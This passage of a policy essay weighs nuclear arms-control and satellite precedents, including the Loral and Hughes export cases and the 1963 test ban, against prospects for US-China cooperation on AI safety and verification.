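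The military's role is a problem for the idea that safety work belongs with organisations far removed from the rivalry. The armed forces are preparing for a possible war with China, and Hart and colleagues note that Congress has long barred them from contact that might expose sensitive military knowledge, including of space operations, to the Chinese army. Yet they have been a dependable source of safety information, probably because collision warnings are routine and reveal little. A clear mandate seems to matter more than neutrality for simple messages, though Yang's rule against mixing scientists and officials may still be the better guide for open-ended research.

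### How far the analogy reaches AI

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so two leaders could agree on a lock or a test ban and order their own employees to comply. Companies build frontier AI and hold most of the knowledge about how it fails, so the satellite dispute behind the Cox Report is a closer precedent. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, launched satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s. After failed launches, they helped Chinese engineers work out what had gone wrong because they wanted their satellites to reach orbit. But the same help can make missiles more reliable, and Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million over export violations.

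AI has the same overlap between safety and capability, probably to a greater degree. A coded lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but RAND notes that research into how AI models work internally, meant to help people check whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Hecker believes that China's nuclear scientists came mainly to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that this knowledge lasts much longer than any particular design. AI safety exchanges could pass on similar knowledge without anyone disclosing a secret.

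The 1963 test ban was also easier to verify than a limit on AI training would be. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so the ban did not need inspectors, whereas a large training run gives off no comparable signal.

The balance of power complicates the comparison most. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1963, when the American arsenal was approaching its peak of about 31,000 weapons, but it could already destroy American cities. That year's hotline agreement and partial test ban did not require it to stay behind. The two countries did not limit their missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. This suggests that a weaker rival may accept safety measures early but resist limits on its strength until it is closer to parity.

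China's present nuclear policy fits that pattern. The United States has about 5,200 nuclear weapons to China's 600, and Beijing refuses to join talks on limiting them because its arsenal is so much smaller. McGuire expects a wide gap in AI to make Beijing more willing to talk. But Hecker points out that China has the money and expertise to match the American arsenal if it chooses. McGuire's plan can work only if Beijing becomes convinced that it cannot match the United States in AI.
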